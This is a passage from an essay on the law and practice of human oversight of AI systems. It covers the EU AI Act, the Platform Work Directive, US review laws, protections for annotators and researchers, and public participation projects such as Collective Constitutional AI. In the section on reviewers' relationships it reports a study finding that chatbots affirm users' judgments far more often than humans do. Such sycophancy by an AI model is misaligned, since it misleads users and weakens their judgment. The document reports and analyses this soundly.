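- understanding its capacities and limits, and monitoring it for faults
- interpreting its outputs correctly
- staying aware of automation bias
- disregarding, overriding or reversing an output
- stopping the system.

Verfassungsblog objects that this presumes "almost superhuman capacities". The objection is fair for the items on noticing and interpreting errors, which the doctors in the heart-sound experiment found hard. The powers to override and stop the system are more realistic, and are more than many reviewers have now. But even when the product has a stop button, the overseer still needs her employer's permission to press it.

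*Article 26*, in the European Commission's official online copy, covers that permission. It requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". A job centre that forbade all overrides would struggle to argue that its staff had the necessary authority. But the article sets no minimum time per case and leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. A welfare office that allows two minutes per file could argue that this is enough, though a regulator or court might disagree. If the system seems to present a risk, the deployer must suspend it and inform the provider, but the article gives the overseer no power to insist on this.

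The Act also doesn't say who the overseer should be. McClune (2026) writes in an opinion piece, *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably*, that the overseer is often a senior employee whom the company let go and then brought back as a contractor to supervise the software that replaced her. McClune gives no figures for how often this happens, but Article 26 would allow it. A company that dislikes a contractor's overrides can choose not to renew her contract.

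Neither article protects an overseer from punishment. Article 87 extends the EU's whistle-blower rules to people who report breaches of the Act, so a caseworker who tells the authorities that her office ignores Article 26 has some protection. Those rules may not help if her manager moves her to another job for cancelling forty flags in a week. Her best defence is then probably ordinary employment law, since employers in most EU countries need a valid ground for dismissal.

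### The delay to December 2027

None of these duties on high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to December 2, 2027, for systems that are high-risk because of their use, as in hiring or welfare, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26. The European Parliament approved the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

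The main reason was that the technical standards weren't ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. This is a reasonable argument for some delay, because a company can't easily prove its oversight is adequate when nobody has agreed how to measure it. It is less clear that employers needed a technical standard before giving reviewers authority to override an AI system.

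A system already on the market when the rules start will be exempt until its design changes significantly, and this may matter more to overseers than the start date. A company could buy a hiring program in November 2027 and use it for years without giving anyone the authority that Article 26 requires. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

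The regulation also weakened a training duty that had applied since February 2025. Organisations previously had to ensure, as far as they could, that staff who work with AI understood it well enough. They now only have to "support the development" of that understanding, without guaranteeing any particular level. According to the regulation, the old duty was a burden on companies, especially small ones. But it was also the Act's only training requirement already in force for most reviewers.

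### Protection for people who override

The EU's strongest protection for overseers is in the Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which covers couriers, drivers and other people who find paid work through apps and websites. It applies to platforms that use automated systems to monitor workers or make decisions about them. Under Article 10, only a human may suspend or close a worker's account. The people who oversee automated decisions must have the competence, training and authority to do so, including the authority to override them, and must be protected from dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment for doing this work.

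Suppose a delivery app flags a courier for fraud because her phone seemed to jump across the city in a minute. A reviewer finds that the phone had lost its signal and keeps her account open. The platform must give him the authority to do this and may not punish him for it.

*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) cites a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of that group said they were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are workers' own reports from outside the EU, but if the share is similar in Europe, a careful reviewer would overturn many decisions, and a platform that wanted quick results might want to replace them.

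He could still find it hard to prove why he lost his job. A platform is unlikely to write that it fired him for overriding the algorithm, and may say instead that he was slow. When couriers believe they lost work for using their rights, the directive requires them only to establish facts that suggest retaliation, and the platform then has to prove that it had another reason. This rule covers people who perform platform work, but doesn't mention the staff who review decisions about them. National legislators could extend it to reviewers, which would make Article 10 much more useful.

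The reviewer also has no power to change the rule about phone locations. If oversight finds a high risk of discrimination, or finds that decisions have infringed workers' rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, including changing the system or ceasing to use it "if appropriate". This provision is unusual and valuable because it connects what overseers find to the design of the system. But the platform makes the change, and the duty might not cover a bad rule that neither infringes workers' rights nor creates a high risk of discrimination.

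A directive binds governments, which have to write it into national law. Until they do, a reviewer generally can't enforce it against a private company. Only four countries met the deadline of December 2, 2026, as Stawiska reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026). Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*, names them as Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight governments that hadn't published a draft, including Germany's and Denmark's.

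The European Commission has urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively", according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive* (2026). The Commission can also take them to court. In 2025 the Court of Justice fined Germany €34 million for its delay in adopting another directive, on whistle-blower protection.

Older law already gives regulators some power over platforms. In August 2026, before the directive was due, Dutch regulators fined Uber €825 million for firing drivers through automated systems. A fine that large gives a platform good reason to put a person in charge of dismissals, but it doesn't by itself give that person any security.

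### Human-review laws in American states

In the United States, states have mostly passed human-review laws for one sector at a time. Khan divides these laws and bills into four types:

- **Simple review** requires that a person take part. A Virginia law from 2025 forbids important criminal justice decisions without human involvement.
- **Worker in command** lets a worker reject, modify or override an output. The proposed federal Right to Override Act would give health workers this right.
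- **Independent evaluation** requires a reviewer to gather her own evidence. SB 947, a 2026 California bill, would require this before an employer acted on an algorithm's recommendation to fire someone.
- **Reserved tasks** keep AI out of certain decisions. A 2025 Texas law prohibits the use of algorithms to deny healthcare benefits.

Virginia's law, in force since July 2025, requires a person to be involved but does not specify how much that person must do. This gap may be harmless when the person is a judge, who already has legal training and a secure job. The law offers much less protection when a junior official works through a long list of parole cases with a risk score for each.

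A more specific Washington law, passed in 2026, requires a physician to review any algorithmic decision that would deny a healthcare benefit. A physician is more likely than a clerk to recognise a bad denial, but her expertise won't help patients much if she works for the insurer and has too little time to review each case properly.

Independent evaluation, unlike the other types of review, can give the reviewer information that the algorithm lacks. A manager can talk to an employee's colleagues and read her past appraisals. Answering first didn't help the heart-sound doctors, but they had only the recording to go on. Gathering more information takes time, so employers have a reason to oppose it, and a hurried manager could look only for evidence that supports the recommendation.

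The Texas approach avoids automation bias in denials by taking the algorithm out of the decision. But an insurer's doctors can wrongly refuse treatment on their own, and a good algorithm might have made fewer mistakes.

Some weaker proposals reward even a cursory review. Khan describes bills that exempt a business from disclosing its use of AI if a human has reviewed the document. If an employee glanced at a letter about a patient's care, the patient might never learn that software wrote it.

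In Khan's August 2026 survey, most of the measures that had become law require a person's involvement or reserve a task for people. Those that would let workers overrule AI systems were mostly still bills, and some had lost their strongest parts. The original version of a New York measure on journalism would have let media workers approve, deny or modify AI-generated content. An earlier version of California's SB 1011, on critical infrastructure, would have banned performance targets that might press workers into accepting a model's recommendations. That ban would have addressed workers' incentives, which a right to override doesn't. The next month, Newsom vetoed AB 2575, which would also have given real protection to people who override AI systems.

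### Whom these laws leave out

The table gives the answers to the four questions for the EU provisions and for Virginia, as an example of a simple review law.

| Law | Who must oversee | What they may change | Training and time | Protection if they say no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Someone at the organisation, when an affected person asks after a solely automated decision | That decision | None stated | None |
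| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 (from December 2027) | People whom the deployer assigns | Single outputs; they can also stop the system | "Necessary" training and support; no minimum time | None in these articles |
| Platform Work Directive, Article 10 | People whom the platform assigns | Automated decisions about workers | Necessary training; "sufficient human resources" | Yes, against dismissal, discipline and other adverse treatment |
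| Virginia's 2025 law | A human decision-maker | The decision at hand | None stated | None |

None of these laws gives an overseer power over a system's objective. Stopping a system affects more than one output, but the system will have the same objective when someone switches it back on. This is partly defensible because judges also apply laws they didn't write, but a private company may set its system's objective without any elected legislature's involvement. The Platform Work Directive goes furthest here, because platforms must consult workers' representatives before introducing automated systems or substantially changing how they use them, though the company still makes the final decision.

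The AI Act gives annotators even less authority. Article 10 requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they prepare their data, including how they label it, and providers must describe their labelling procedures in technical documentation that regulators can inspect. If the Sofia firm's face labels went into a high-risk system, a regulator could read the list of seven ethnicities and ask who had chosen it. But the Act doesn't require anyone to consult the annotators, and Article 26 covers only people who oversee a system in use.

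The Platform Work Directive probably covers many annotators as workers rather than as overseers. It applies to work done entirely online, wherever the platform has its headquarters, and requires the same protection for people who work through an intermediary. But the work must take place in the EU, so the directive doesn't cover Juan, whose platform banned him in Venezuela without giving a reason, or John, who joined Outlier from Brighton.

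Suppose Gonzalo, who disagreed with his requester's definition of hate speech, did the same work from Milan. He labels "kick the latinos out" as hateful, and the platform refuses to pay because his answer doesn't match its gold label. Under Article 11 he could demand written reasons and ask for a review, and the platform would have to reply within two weeks. If the refusal infringed his rights, the platform would have to correct the decision or compensate him. He might get his money, but the definition of hate speech would stay the same. The directive's duty to correct a faulty system covers the software that manages Gonzalo, not the model trained on his labels.

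A requester that pays for human judgment has good grounds for dismissing annotators who don't provide it. McClune cites a 404 Media report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for using AI to do the grading. But an annotator who departs from the instructions because she thinks they are wrong has no special protection, since none of these laws treats her disagreement as oversight.

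### Safety researchers inside AI developers

Overseers who work inside an AI developer may know far more about a model than any annotator, but still depend on the company for their jobs. A company can write the confidentiality rules for the researchers who test its models, judge whether someone has broken a rule, and choose the penalty.

A developer has legitimate reasons to control information about its models, because that information could help competitors or attackers. But researchers who work with an outside evaluator have to share some information with it, and a developer could use a strict confidentiality policy to get rid of critics.

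A researcher deciding whether to raise a concern with an evaluator has to guess how her employer would see it. She may stay silent even if the company never intended to discourage her.

The laws in the table would probably not help her, because her job doesn't involve reviewing a deployer's high-risk system or overseeing decisions about platform workers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, comes closer. It protects safety staff at large AI developers who report a catastrophic danger or a breach of that law to the authorities, to a manager, or to a colleague with the power to investigate. An outside evaluator is not among those recipients.

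## Can the people in the loop gain a say over goals and categories?

Even where the law protects overseers, it doesn't let them decide what a system is for. Some critics think this imbalance is inherent in human oversight, because whoever pays for a system will set its aims and leave other people to correct its outputs. Others think organisations made these rules and can change them. Several projects that tried to give reviewers, annotators or the public a larger role provide some evidence on who is right.

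The projects differ in how much power they hand over. In 1969 the policy analyst Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder, and *Living constitutions* (2026) applies her idea to the documents that set out an AI model's values. At the bottom, officials stage participation to legitimise decisions they have already made. In the middle, they inform or consult people but don't have to act on what they hear. People share power or control the decision only at the top. *Living constitutions* says consultation can be legitimate but serves a different purpose from granting binding authority.

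Mona Sloane and her co-authors warned in *Participation Is Not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (2020) of "participation-washing", in which the appearance of involvement makes a project look more democratic than it is. This is close to the complaint that a reviewer's presence makes a bad system look acceptable. One way to check for participation-washing is to see what happens when participants want something the organiser doesn't.

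### Public approval before adoption

Green proposes replacing policies that rely on reviewers with what he calls institutional oversight. A government agency that wanted to use an algorithm for a high-stakes decision would first have to justify using it in a written report. The public or a democratically accountable body would then review the report and decide whether to approve it.

The agency would first have to show that an algorithm should play any part in the decision. Green would ban some uses, such as police facial recognition, however accurate the system is. For other uses, the answer depends on how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm has proved in tests:

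| | Decision needs little discretion | Decision needs a lot of discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Less trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit | Only people |
| **More trustworthy algorithm** | Mostly or only the algorithm | Mostly or only people, with an algorithm where research shows a benefit |

A welfare office might therefore let well-tested software check whether a claimant has filled in every box on a form. People would, by default, decide whether a woman with three addresses is hiding something, because that takes discretion.

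If people will work with the algorithm, the agency must also show that the combination improves decisions. Green suggests testing it in a laboratory, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who would use it. The agency would keep monitoring it after adoption, for example by checking overrides for racial disparities. The heart-sound experiment supports such testing. Green had listed asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the algorithm's as a promising idea, but it did not help the doctors in that experiment.

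Green points to existing procedures for the approval. Under a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, city departments need the City Council's approval before they use surveillance technology. The department publishes a report, and the council discusses it at an open meeting before voting. For state and federal agencies, Green prefers the "notice-and-comment" procedure that American agencies use to make regulations. The agency publishes its proposal, takes public comments, and must explain how the final version responds to them. Courts often check whether the agency has given this explanation.

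A council vote gives outsiders much more power than a comment does. If claimants persuaded the council that moving house is a poor sign of fraud, the council could refuse the software until the office removed that rule, and the office could not overrule the council. Under notice-and-comment, the agency still decides, although a judge may examine its reasons. Neither procedure gives caseworkers a vote, but a caseworker who had cancelled forty flags would be a strong witness at the council meeting.

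The proposal as a whole is untried. None of the 41 policies Green studied required public approval, or tests before adoption of how people and algorithms work together. The proposal also covers only governments, so it would not apply to a private hospital's sepsis alert. And the vote could go against claimants, since a council whose voters worry about fraud may approve a harsh system. Claimants would at least know which council members had approved it and could vote against them.

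In *Against "Democratizing AI"* (2022), the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich objects to the general demand that more people take part in more decisions about AI. He argues, among other things, that broad participation duplicates institutions that already govern and takes a lot of time and money. He would rather make existing administration more democratic. His objection is weak against Green, who mostly gives councils and agencies more to do, but stronger against having a thousand members of the public write a chatbot's principles.

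Even there, Himmelreich's argument depends on existing institutions doing their job. Austin (2026) argues in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that US institutions aren't doing theirs, and that a handful of executives and officials make the decisions in private meetings. Austin cites a poll in which 86% of Americans supported independent safety standards even if these slowed AI development. The poll suggests that the people deciding now have different priorities from the public, though it can't show that the public would write good rules.

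### The people around the reviewer

Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, focuses more on systems already in use. In her relational theory, the quality of oversight depends less on how one person handles one machine than on that person's relationships with colleagues, developers, and the people affected by the person's decisions. Adam Hart's case fits the theory well, since it took a physician who overheard the argument to change the treatment.

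Banks expects AI to weaken these relationships. A risk score that looks certain gives a professional less reason to ask a colleague. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users. In a study she cites, leading models affirmed people's judgments 49% more often than other humans did, and users preferred the models that did this. Somebody who gets used to agreement may find a colleague's criticism harder to take. Nobody has yet tested this prediction by measuring how many errors isolated reviewers miss.

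Contact with developers matters most for power over the design. Banks draws on work by Pakarinen and Huising, who describe professionals correcting datasets and helping technologists design and monitor models. A caseworker who met the developers every month could explain why people move house, and might learn that colleagues in other offices kept cancelling the same flag. These meetings would probably improve the software and could help people discover that a category is wrong, but the developers could still keep that category unless a rule or contract obliged them to change it.

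### Choosing whose labels count

Annotators' disagreements usually disappear when engineers take a majority vote. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, wanted developers to decide openly whose views should prevail. Their method works in three steps:

1. The developer describes a jury, for example twelve seats of which six go to women.
2. A model that has learned from each annotator's past labels predicts how every one of them would label a new comment.
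3. The system fills the seats with matching annotators many times over, and reports the typical verdict along with the predicted dissent.

A simplified example shows how much the allocation of jury seats can matter. Suppose that 80% of a dataset's Latino annotators would call Gonzalo's sentence, "kick the latinos out", toxic, but only 40% of the others would. If Latinos are a tenth of the annotators, 44% of all annotators would call it toxic, and a classifier trained on the majority's view would not flag it. If the developer gives Latinos half the seats, about 60% of the jury would call it toxic and the classifier would flag it.

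Gordon and colleagues asked 18 moderators of online communities to choose juries for judging toxic comments. The moderators' juries had 2.9 times as many non-White jurors and 31.5 times as many non-binary jurors as a large existing dataset would have produced. Using these juries changed the classifier's verdict on 14% of comments. The moderators clearly had views about whose judgment should count, which a standard classifier would not have reflected.

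The annotators gain less say than the word "jury" suggests. The jurors are predictions based on labels that people gave earlier, so the annotators don't hear the case or get a chance to change their minds, as real jurors do. Nobody asks Gonzalo about the new comment, and he can't say that "toxic" is the wrong question. The developer also picks the jury, and could pick one that lets the sentence through. Gordon and colleagues describe the method as progress "in the hands of a well-intentioned actor", and say it opens the way to choosing juries more democratically.

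The method also raises the problem of who represents whom. It models individuals, so it doesn't assume that all Latinos think alike. But a Latino annotator from Texas may read a sentence differently from Gonzalo in Venezuela, and neither agreed to speak for anyone else. The method's best feature is that it makes these choices explicit. If a company published its juries, people could object to the number of seats their group had, which they can't easily do when the majority rule is hidden in the training procedure.

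### A constitution from 1,002 people

In 2023 Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project let members of the public write the principles instead of applying them. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,002 American adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on each other's proposals. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

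The researchers then had to turn the votes into a constitution. Software sorted the voters into two groups with different patterns of opinion, one nearly twice as large as the other. Each statement got a score equal to the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second group that agreed:

score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

The researchers included statements that scored above about 0.723. A statement with equal support in both groups therefore needed about 85% in each, since 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.723. A statement with 90% support in the larger group and 40% in the smaller one would have scored only 0.36 and been left out, even though more than 70% of all participants supported it.

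*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule among the participants. The scoring rule partly addresses this by letting the smaller group block a principle, but it protects only minorities that the software identifies as a group. Suppose one person in ten in each group uses a wheelchair, and all of them reject a statement that everybody else accepts. The statement still scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and goes into the constitution.

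These participants' constitution overlapped with Anthropic's by about 50%. They paid more attention to disabled people than Anthropic had, and one of their new principles was that responses should be accessible and adaptable for people with disabilities. They also put more weight on objectivity and more often described good behaviour instead of forbidding bad behaviour.

Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same, including the data and settings. The public's model showed less social bias on all nine dimensions of a standard test, including disability. The two models did about equally well at language and mathematics. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained the evidence, while the other declined to answer. The researchers had no direct measure of how closely either model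 followed its constitution, but the comparison is good evidence that different principles produced different behaviour.

The participants had more say than any annotator described so far, because they could propose a principle that nobody at the company had thought of. But the researchers still made many decisions. They screened out people who knew nothing about generative AI, after such participants had caused problems in a pilot. They wrote 21 statements to start the discussion, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's constitution. They removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered irrelevant, such as "The AI should report illegal activity", which called for an ability that training could not give the model. They set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's, and reworded each statement as an instruction.

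Most of these choices were sensible, and Huang and colleagues published them with their data so others could check them. A larger gap is that nobody voted on what to do when principles conflict, so that was left to the model. Even if Irene had persuaded a thousand people that a chatbot should consider everyone an answer affects, they would not have decided how to weigh the mother's wishes against the daughter's.

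### What developers did with the answers

Participants could write a constitution, but they couldn't make Anthropic use it. In 2024, the company added one principle from the experiment, on disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. But the much longer constitution of January 2026 doesn't mention the experiment, as the legal scholar Gilad Abiri complains in *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* (2026). Abiri also says it incorporates none of the experiment's lessons, which is harder to establish because the company could have arrived at some of the same values independently. His main argument, that publishing a document doesn't make a company accountable to its readers, doesn't depend on that claim.

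Anthropic has since consulted scholars, clergy and others from more than 15 religious and cross-cultural groups. *Widening the conversation on frontier AI* describes these talks, which the company hopes "might inform" the constitution. One conversation, about mentors who act as an external conscience, led to an experiment in which Claude could call up a reminder of its ethical commitments during a task. With this option, Claude misbehaved markedly less often on several internal tests. This is real influence, but it came from a good idea that the company was free to ignore. A Lawfare article left open whether outsiders who examine the constitution will ever have authority to amend it.

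For OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four responses to each of several prompts and explained their choices. They worked much as annotators do, but followed their own preferences instead of a requester's instructions. OpenAI then had a model rank the same responses according to the company's Model Spec, and found that people agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience or conspiracy theories.

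The 80% is weak evidence that the public supports the Spec. The participants never reviewed the document, OpenAI chose the prompts, and the ranking model had learned from earlier data on human preferences, which may have pushed it towards the crowd's view. The disagreements were more useful because researchers and AI systems turned them into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, postponed others and set the rest aside. It did not check the final proposals with the participants, and says that a process with so many automated parts may not be legitimate enough.

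Developers have a reasonable case for keeping the final say. They own the model, have to answer for the harm it does, and may know about risks that participants can't see. For example, OpenAI's reviewers considered whether a permissive rule would allow mass manipulation, which nobody could judge by ranking single answers. But ownership alone doesn't justify giving developers the final say, since carmakers own their designs and still follow safety rules they didn't write. Responsibility for harm is a good reason to let a company refuse a proposal, but the company should still have to explain its refusal. A developer could borrow the notice-and-comment rule and promise to either adopt whatever a representative panel supports or explain publicly why not. OpenAI did part of this by publishing its participants' answers and discussing some of the proposals it had rejected.

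These exercises were consultation in Arnstein's sense. They don't look staged, because the participants changed something. A company would be using them as cover if it cited them as proof that the public had approved its model.

Consulting people more carefully doesn't by itself give them more power. In November 2025, six companies, including Meta and Microsoft, took part in a forum on AI agents with 503 people from India and the United States. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, explains that participants received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups before giving their opinions. They were cautious about using agents for medical and financial tasks, but more open to it if a person had to approve the final action. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* describes the forum as public consultation and an important step towards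 understanding what people expect. Neither account mentions a promise to follow the results.

The forum also shows that the public can ask for a safeguard that works badly, as approval prompts did in Anthropic's test of its coding agent. A briefing for such a forum should include that kind of evidence, because people who want control over an agent may otherwise settle for an approval prompt that gives them little of it.

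Some public input reaches companies by shaping what they test. The Collective Intelligence Project reports in *Democracy and AI* that Meta, Cohere and the British and American AI safety institutes used findings from its international surveys to help decide what to evaluate. This could matter a good deal, since engineers tend to fix the faults they test for. However, the claim comes from the group that runs the surveys, and its partners could have chosen to ignore the findings.

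In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a citizens' assembly that would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of both AI developers and national governments. Its independence would prevent a company from choosing the questions or suppressing the answers. But the assembly would need someone to carry out its decisions, most likely those same developers and governments.

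### When users look for the faults

Users can also report faults that nobody asked them about. In *WeAudit*, Deng, Wang and colleagues (2025) built a system that helps ordinary people test image generators for bias. A user enters two prompts, compares the pictures side by side, looks at others' findings, and writes a report that other users can discuss and verify. In an early study, one participant asked for "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in how the model connected people with objects, and tried versions set in the United States and in Africa.

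Involving users in this way is worthwhile because they notice things that experts miss. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed generated pictures and found that the models tended to show disabled people as sad, lonely and in wheelchairs. For their own evaluation, Deng and colleagues had 45 users test Stable Diffusion, an open-source image generator, over three weeks. They then interviewed ten people who work on generative AI in industry, who found the reports insightful and could imagine using the system in their work.

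Unlike the annotators in Sofia, these users could report a kind of harm that no list contained, which gave them influence over categories. But the study followed the reports only as far as interviews in which people imagined using them. It did not show that any report changed a model, and a company could ignore findings it disliked.

Sloane and her co-authors point out that much of what machine learning projects call participation is really work, often done without recognition. User audits could easily become unrecognised work too. Practitioners told Deng and colleagues that they wanted users' experiences to cover their own teams' blind spots, a service that companies normally pay for. Paying the auditors would address the complaint about unrecognised work. Publishing each report and what the company did about it would show whether users had any effect.

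### What data workers' organisations want

Annotators have organised mainly around their working conditions. In Kenya, the Data Labelers Association campaigns for better pay, mental health care and benefits, and for an end to strict non-disclosure agreements. Its secretary general, Michael Geoffrey Asia, used to spend eight hours a day labelling pornography frame by frame, then work a second job as the human writing messages for AI sex bots. He told the journalist Jason Koebler that the work had damaged his health and his marriage (*'AI Is African Intelligence'*, 2026).

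These demands deserve support whether or not meeting them would improve the models. But if the association won better pay and mental health care, annotators would still choose from the same labels. The effect on their choices would be indirect, because annotators with savings can better afford to lose a job over an honest answer. Ending non-disclosure agreements might do more, because annotators could then discuss their doubts with each other and show the instructions to a journalist.

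A new group, Data Workers United, wants to connect such organisations across countries. *Datenarbeiter:innen hinter KI vereinen ihre Kräfte* (Dachwitz, 2026) reports that more than a hundred people joined the group's first online event in late November 2026. The group brings together data workers from countries including Argentina, Brazil, Kenya, Germany and the United States with two established organisations. One is the Distributed AI Research Institute, whose head of research, Milagros Miceli, led the fieldwork in Buenos Aires and Sofia. Over the next two years the group plans to offer training, build a network and support labour disputes, and it is considering a global congress in autumn 2027.

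Its stated aims are also mostly about pay, protection and recognition. Miceli told Dachwitz that data workers should be able to fight together for the pay, protection and respect they deserve. At the launch, workers asked for more visibility, and a colleague from Venezuela advised those without a community to start by talking to others and collecting information. This is sensible advice for people who work alone under confidentiality agreements, because they would have to take these steps before they could bargain over anything, including labels.

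The group may not speak for annotators in general. A hundred people is few compared with the 900,000 workers that noyb attributes to Outlier alone, and a philanthropic network founded by eBay's Pierre Omidyar and his wife Pam funds the initiative. But the same doubt applies more strongly to requesters, who currently decide what annotators' answers mean without any claim to represent them. An organisation can reduce the doubt by recruiting members and holding elections.

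In Germany, elected works councils represent a company's employees, and staff have set them up at TikTok and at the outsourcing firms Majorel and Telus. Data Workers United names works councils as an inspiration. German law gives a works council a say over technology that monitors staff, so it could refuse software that recorded every keystroke. It has much less say over labels, because it negotiates with the employer, and an outsourcing firm's client usually writes the labeling instructions.

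### Bargaining over the system itself

Collective agreements have already limited what employers can do with AI. Unions have won limits on surveillance and protections against job losses, according to *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* (2026), a report by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank with partners in the labour movement. These gains are important, but they concern what AI does to workers and don't give workers a say in what an AI system is for.

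American nurses have come closer to that with the contracts that let their estimates override the software's, and with the one that got Melissa Beebe a formal discussion of the BioButton. A contract that went further could require the union's approval of the conditions that trigger an alert. Hospitals would resist, and could fairly object that patients also have a stake in those conditions but don't belong to the union. Patients' representatives would need a place in the talks too.

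Nurses are better placed than annotators to gain a say over goals and categories because they are hard to replace and work for the organisation that chooses the system. Annotators often work for a subcontractor that has no authority over the labels. This problem comes more from how companies buy annotation than from the work itself, and a client could address it in its contract with the vendor.

Such a contract could require a "none of these" option on every form and pay for the time annotators spend explaining objections. It could also name someone at the client who must reply. The client would still make the final decision, so its engineers would have consistent data. The annotation firm in Sofia could not have promised any of this alone, because the list of ethnicities came from its client. If the client had agreed to such a contract, the annotators could have objected to the list.
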